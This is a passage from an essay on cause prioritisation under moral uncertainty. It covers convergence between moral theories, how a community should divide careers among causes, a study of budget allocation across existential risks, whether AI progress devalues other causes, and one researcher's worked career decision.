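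*Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, a reply to Lewis, gives reasons why people who do and don't prioritise the far future might honestly reach the same answer. One is the size of the risk. If Ord's one in six is right and the risk is spread evenly over the century, each person's annual risk from existential catastrophe is about 0.17%, more than thirty times the cited risk of dying from malaria. Another is that governments plan so little beyond the next couple of years that better planning would help both people alive now and their descendants. Even someone planning for a trillion years mostly sets goals for the next 10 to 25 years.

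A critic answered most of these points in the comments. If only present lives count, even a large risk may be too hard to reduce for the work to compete with malaria nets. Two people who both want the world to be stronger in 25 years may also want to build different things. The essay had claimed only that agreement would not be suspicious, and admitted that the case felt a little contrived.

Moral theories may also agree because of how they were selected. Lewis suspects that philosophers drop theories that clash too often with common sense, so the remaining theories resemble one another. When Kantians and utilitarians both condemn theft, they may be repeating an intuition that helped to select both theories. Shared factual assumptions can also produce agreement. If the total view and the present-people view both put pandemic prevention first because the analyst used the same high estimate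 of the risk for both, she has one piece of evidence, and an error in that estimate would undo both verdicts.

Agreement between moral theories is stronger evidence when the theories could easily have disagreed and different people worked out what each one recommends. The essay's author recalls that Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps start new charities, was looking for policies with near-term benefits and ranked government planning for risks such as pandemics very highly. That finding supports pandemic planning more than a longtermist's later claim that it also helps people alive today. Modest claims are also safer, because it would take much less of a coincidence for pandemic planning to be best for the far future and good for people now than for it to be best for both.

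### A checklist

The analyst can go through these checks once a year, and again before she advises on a large grant.

1. **Alternatives:** get the three best programmes in each rival cause from someone who works on it, and spend as long on them as on her own.
2. **Selection:** record her estimates, then ask someone who studied the case for existential risk and chose another cause.
3. **Drift:** take a view she has changed recently, cross out the social causes of the change, and see what the remaining reasons support.
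4. **Optimiser's curse:** write a margin of error beside each score, pull the shakiest scores furthest towards the average, and calculate how wrong the leader would have to be to lose.
5. **Definitions:** mark which risks count as disasters on every theory in the table and which on only one or two.
6. **Convergence:** if one programme wins on several theories, ask a person who hasn't seen that result to search again from one of the other theories.

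## Deciding whether to work on one cause

An analyst who has checked herself for tunnel vision may still conclude that several causes deserve support. Dividing a career among them is harder than dividing a foundation's money, so she has to decide whether her moral uncertainty requires her to work on more than one.

### Why a career divides badly

Suppose a researcher does one unit of useful work in her first year in a field, two in her second, and so on up to ten in her tenth, after which she stops improving. Ten years in one field produce 55 units. Five years in each of two fields produce 15 + 15 = 30, because she starts again as a beginner in the sixth year.

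She can hold several moral views without accepting that loss, because choosing what to work on is different from choosing what to believe. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) discusses a similar distinction in science between believing a theory and pursuing it. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move the continents, and only a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off with a few people like du Toit than with none, even if the evidence then was against them.

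A group can keep more options open than any of its members could. *Science and Rationality for One and All* (2014) compares a thousand scientists working together with a thousand hermits. Each hermit would try the most promising approaches, repeating the others' work, while the community could also explore approaches that look unpromising. In the same way, one person can work on pandemics and another on farm animals, although each gives some weight to the moral view behind the other's work. In her talk *Doing good together*, Greaves argues that individuals can recognise the need to coordinate without thinking of their community as an agent in its own right.

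Some careers let one person support several causes. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, an essay by someone who had spent two years working only on that subject, suggests earning a high salary to give away, or doing work that serves many causes, such as research that compares them. A donor who changes her mind can redirect her next donation, whereas a specialist may have to retrain. But the essay warns that donors may become less committed to giving as they get richer, and a pandemic researcher may not have skills that earn a high salary.

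### When everyone makes the same choice

A community covers several causes only if its members choose different ones. *EAs underestimate uncertainty in cause prioritisation* (freedomandutility, 2022) argued that effective altruists concentrate on too few causes, given how unsure they are about which is best. Karthik Tadepalli agreed and explained in a comment why they do so.

Ten people might share his credences about which cause is best: 30% for AI, 20% each for biosecurity, animal welfare and global development, and 10% for something else. Each can have only one career. If they all choose the cause they think is most likely to be best, all ten will work on AI, even though each thinks there is a 70% chance that another cause is better.

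Tadepalli thought the ideal division would match the credences, with three people on AI, two on each of the next three causes and one on something else. Other commenters doubted that uncertainty alone could justify this, and they were right. Suppose that work on the best cause does one unit of good per person and work on the others does none. Ten people on AI can then expect to do 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of good, while the divided group can expect

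0.3 × 3 + 3 × (0.2 × 2) + 0.1 × 1 = 2.2.

Diminishing returns reverse the result. If the good done grows with the square root of the number of people, ten people on AI can expect 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95 units, and the divided group can expect about 1.47. No other division of the ten does better. This division matches their credences partly because the group is small. With a thousand people, the best division would be about 409 on AI, 182 on each of the next three causes and 45 on something else.

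Kitcher found the same pattern among imaginary chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They all agree that one method is more likely to succeed than another, so they all use it, and they never find the answer. In one version of his model, the chance that a method succeeds with n workers is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. If there are N workers and the two methods cannot both succeed, the best number for the first method is

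n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

With ten chemists, p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.2, n is about 6.7, so seven should use the better method and three the other. Their chance of success is then 59%, compared with 52% if all ten use the better method. If k is only 0.05, all ten should use the better method, because the tenth chemist adds more to the chance of success by joining the other nine than by using the second method alone.

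### Ways to spread people out

The simplest remedy is for each person to consider how many people already work on each cause. Suppose the ten choose one at a time, with square-root returns. The first joins AI, and the next three each join a different 20% cause. The fifth joins AI, the sixth joins "something else", and the seventh joins AI. The last three each join a different 20% cause, which brings those causes to two people each. The group reaches the best division without a coordinator.

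This works only if they choose one at a time and know what the others have chosen. If all ten read on the same day that farm animal charities are short of staff, they may all train for that work and find that the shortage has ended by the time they qualify.

Self-interest can also keep people out of crowded fields. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model scientists who compete to solve an important problem first. In one example, the prize is worth 15 after subtracting the value of the work that competitors neglect, and entering reduces each scientist's payoff by 4. Alice, Bob and Carol have resources of 10, 5 and 4, and each entrant's chance of winning is their share of the entrants' combined resources. If only Alice and Bob enter, Alice expects 15 × 10/15 − 4 = 6 and Bob expects 1. If Carol joined them, she would expect 15 × 4/19 − 4, a loss of about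 0.8, so she stays out.

Someone who only wants a problem solved loses nothing when another person solves it first, so she has less to deter her from working on it. She therefore needs to ask what her own work would add. Bergstrom and colleagues warn that self-interested choices don't always divide people efficiently among problems either.

Another remedy is comparative advantage, which 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* illustrates with two people and two vacancies. Carlie would do 2 units of good in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would do 1 or 4. If Carlie takes outreach and Dave takes research, they do 7 + 1 = 8 units. If they swap, they do 2 + 4 = 6. So Dave should take the research job, even though he is better at outreach and Carlie is better at research than he is. But if Dave insists on outreach, Carlie does more good in research,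 because a second person in outreach would add nothing.

Differences in aptitude could also lead some of the ten to choose different causes. Someone who would be more than one and a half times as good at biosecurity as at AI should choose biosecurity even if she ignores crowding, since 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* argues that people should put personal fit first even when it takes them into a cause they don't consider a top priority. But Tadepalli pointed out that fit won't spread people across causes if a movement mostly attracts programmers.

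The most ambitious remedy is to plan the whole division. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, a guide that shares its title with Greaves's talk, recommends listing the best opportunities open to a community, working out how many people each should have, and then taking whichever job moves the community closest to that division. Even if everyone agreed on the top priorities, its rough ideal would be:

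- 40% of people in the most effective area
- 23% in the next one or two areas
- 12% in research on priorities
- 15% across neglected areas that might later prove important
- 10% in areas with a high probability of success.

80,000 Hours says any of these figures could easily change by ten points or more. A plan can account for things that individuals miss, such as the value of exploring a new field on everyone's behalf, but it also exposes everyone who follows it to the planner's mistakes. It makes sense for most people to start by finding out who already works where, and to use comparative advantage when they know something about the other candidates.

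A person can't justify specializing in one cause by saying that others in the community cover the rest if her own cause is already crowded. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* accepts that this applies to AI safety, which already gets a lot of attention and money from effective altruists. When someone would be equally good at working on two causes, the essay leans towards the more neglected one.

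### How evenly to divide resources

People who spread resources may spread them too evenly. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) asked participants to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk and to divide $100 million among three independent risks. Participants saw the probability of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on that risk would reduce it. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the disasters happened, and each person worked on six of 120 problems.

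Humanity has to survive every risk, so the probabilities of survival multiply. Suppose people have a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. Their chance of surviving both is 1.6%, and they can improve it in two ways:

- Raise survival of the first risk from 4% to 9%: 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6%.
- Raise survival of the second risk from 40% to 80%: 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%.

Raising the chance of surviving one risk from 4% to 9% helps more than raising the chance of surviving another from 40% to 80%, because the first multiplies the overall chance of survival by 2.25 and the second only by 2. If a dollar buys the same number of percentage points against either risk, it should go to the risk that people are less likely to survive.

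The first experiment had 783 American participants, and the two versions of the second had 797 and 492. Participants split the money more evenly than was best. On a measure of spread where an even three-way split scores 1.10, their divisions averaged 1.03 and the best divisions averaged 0.83. They gave more to risks that money could easily reduce, but not enough to those that people were least likely to survive. The second experiment described the benefits as gains in survival, and one version also stated by how much spending the whole budget on each risk would multiply the chance of surviving it, but the divisions were no better. In the version that stated these multiples, 59% of participants failed a check that they had understood the task, compared with about a third in the others.

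The participants' figure of 1.03 seems to come from their average division of the money on each problem. If so, it may overstate how evenly individuals divided the money, because the average can be fairly even when people concentrate on different risks.

Multiplying the chances of survival matters less when all the risks are small. Reducing one risk by one percentage point raises overall survival by one point times the chance of surviving all the other risks. In the example, that is 0.40 points for the first risk and 0.04 for the second, a tenfold difference. If AI and engineered pandemics were the only two risks, at Ord's estimates of 10% and 3%, the gain would be 0.97 points for AI and 0.90 for pandemics, a difference of about 8%. When every risk is below 1%, an analyst can just compare how many points of risk each dollar removes.

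If returns were constant, she would then put nearly everything into the risk she could reduce most with the same resources. Elga and colleagues used constant returns in the experiment but call them unrealistic in most cases, and diminishing returns would justify spreading resources across more risks.

The result also covers only survival. Preventing an asteroid strike is worth little if a pandemic kills everyone anyway, which is why the probabilities of surviving each risk are multiplied. But a child saved from malaria benefits whether or not factory farms close, so the benefits of health and farm animal work are added. The participants also knew exactly what they were trying to achieve, so someone who supports both pandemic prevention and farm animal work because she is unsure what matters isn't making their mistake. She still has reason to distrust an even split chosen only because it feels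 balanced.

Elga and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers complete budgets to compare, with the overall risk for each, instead of one project at a time. The group of ten could likewise compare "all ten on AI" with other ways of dividing all ten people before anyone picks a job.

### Whether AI makes other causes pointless

Some people think a community shouldn't spread its efforts across causes, because advanced AI will determine the future whatever anyone achieves on other problems. Rethink Priorities examined three versions of this argument in 2025.

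The most hopeful argument for working only on AI is that systems that do what people want will soon solve the other problems. Rethink Priorities replies that even if this happens in five years, five years of progress against malaria is worth having. Some problems also persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Good HIV drugs already exist, but patients go without them when governments cut the programmes that deliver them. Factory farming, unlike malaria, has companies that lobby for it. Those companies will have AI too, and may use it to make factory farming cheaper and more widespread.

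This reply is stronger for political obstacles than for technical ones. If AI made cultured meat much cheaper than chicken, investors might build enough factories within a few years, and people might switch because of the price. People have been slow to accept meat substitutes, but those substitutes have rarely been much cheaper.

A second version of the argument, that nothing else matters because AI will probably kill everyone or leave people worse than dead, holds only if disaster is nearly certain. Rethink Priorities points out that nuclear war could also undo most other work, yet few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing it. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe removes at most 10% of a health programme's expected value, and even the 25% median from the summit on existential security would leave at least three quarters. If disaster were nearly certain, children saved by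 the programme would still have the years before it.

In the remaining version, the advice is to save money and wait, because AI will change the world so much that today's plans will be obsolete. Rethink Priorities answers that a field that stops work will lose its experts, that some knowledge will stay useful, such as which animals can suffer, and that the same uncertainty affects work on AI. It adds that if AI is equally likely to help or hinder a project, the two possibilities may cancel out. That last point is weak, because waiting can still be worthwhile for someone who expects to learn whether AI will help or hinder. The prospect of learning this is a better reason to delay a thirty-year project than a campaign that would free hens from cages next year.

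Confident predictions of total change have failed before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century humanity would be extinct, reduced to barbarism, or united under a world government.

These replies show that other causes keep some of their value, but AI could still matter more. On the funder's present-people view, the health programme scored 10 and the existential risk programme 2. If the existential risk score stays the same, AI would have to remove more than 80% of the health programme's value before existential risk came first. The same is true of farm animals on the animal-inclusive view.

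AI progress in 2026 has been fast, especially in programming and mathematics, where computers can often check the answers. This weakens the case for slow projects in every field. Suppose a project's benefits arrive evenly over twenty years and stop when AI makes it obsolete. The project keeps 75% of its value if that happens after fifteen years and 25% if it happens after five. In the five-year case, a health project that started at 10 would score 2.5, barely above existential risk. A project that delivers all its benefits in two years would lose nothing in either case.

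Fast AI progress can also make work on other causes more urgent. People who want AI developers to take animals into account, or who want laws against new forms of intensive farming, may have only a few years to influence the outcome. An analyst should therefore consider when each project's benefits will arrive and how AI would affect them, rather than dismiss a whole cause.

### One researcher's decision

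After six years on existential risk, the analyst works on pandemic prevention and wants to plan her next twenty years. Her credences haven't changed, but she simplifies her person-affecting view so that only people alive now count.

She first works out how the causes compare if each theory is true. She assumes that they would compare the same way for equal amounts of skilled work as they did for the funder's grants. For her theories about duties, virtue and suffering, she uses the funder's animal-inclusive scores as a rough substitute. She then scales the scores so that the best cause on each view gets 1 and having no effect gets 0. This scaling ignores the larger stakes of the first view, so it is a demanding test of her own cause.

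| View | Credence | Pandemic prevention | Health | Farm animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every future person counts | 0.50 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Only present people count | 0.30 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other theories | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Next she considers personal fit. If her skills grow as in the earlier example, twenty more years in her own field would produce 194 units of work, and twenty years in a new field would produce 155. Multiplying these by the totals in the table gives about 116 for pandemic prevention, 50 for health and 31 for farm animals. Another cause would have to be about 25% better per unit of work to justify a move. If she had only four working years left, it would have to be 3.4 times as good. Her past six years matter to this decision only because they improve her future work.

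She also has to consider what other people would do. 80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer how good the next candidate is and what that person would do otherwise. Suppose the next candidate would do her job 90% as well. If she leaves for health, he does 105 units of good in her job and she does 50 in health, for a total of 155. If she stays, she does 116 and he works elsewhere. Staying is better only if his work elsewhere would do more than about 39 units of good.

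An analyst who ranks pandemic prevention first may still have reason to move into health, depending on what the candidate to replace her would otherwise do. If he would return to a job that does little good, she should leave and let him take over. If her employer says he would take another pandemic job, worth about 80, she should stay.

The analyst won't exaggerate a risk to win a grant, or threaten or injure anyone to make the future safer, however large the estimated benefit. Theories based on duties forbid such acts. Someone who accepts the total view could imagine a case that justified one, but still has strong reasons to follow the same rules, because one discovered lie could discredit a whole field and people easily persuade themselves that their own case is an exception. 80,000 Hours asks for more than ordinary honesty in important matters, including telling people unwelcome facts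 they haven't asked about.

She also won't release dangerous information on her own judgement. 80,000 Hours quotes a case from Bostrom and two colleagues in which scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. If ten scientists each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. 80,000 Hours recommends following the group's median view on risky actions.

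Changing course will get harder as she gains credentials and contacts, so she writes down now what would make her reconsider:

- Her credence in the view that every future person counts falls below about 31%, with the rest still divided three to two. Health would then be the better choice, even allowing for the next candidate's other job.
- Her credence that the danger will end soon falls below about 2%, if the alternative is a constant risk of 20% a century. With the funder's figures, she should then move to health.
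- The next candidate's other job disappears, or her employer finds someone who would do her work better than she does.
- An independent evaluation finds that her programme does little to reduce the risk of a pandemic.
- AI systems take over most of her research, or seem likely to make it obsolete before it produces results.

She gives the list to a friend who works on farm animals and asks him to go through it with her every January.
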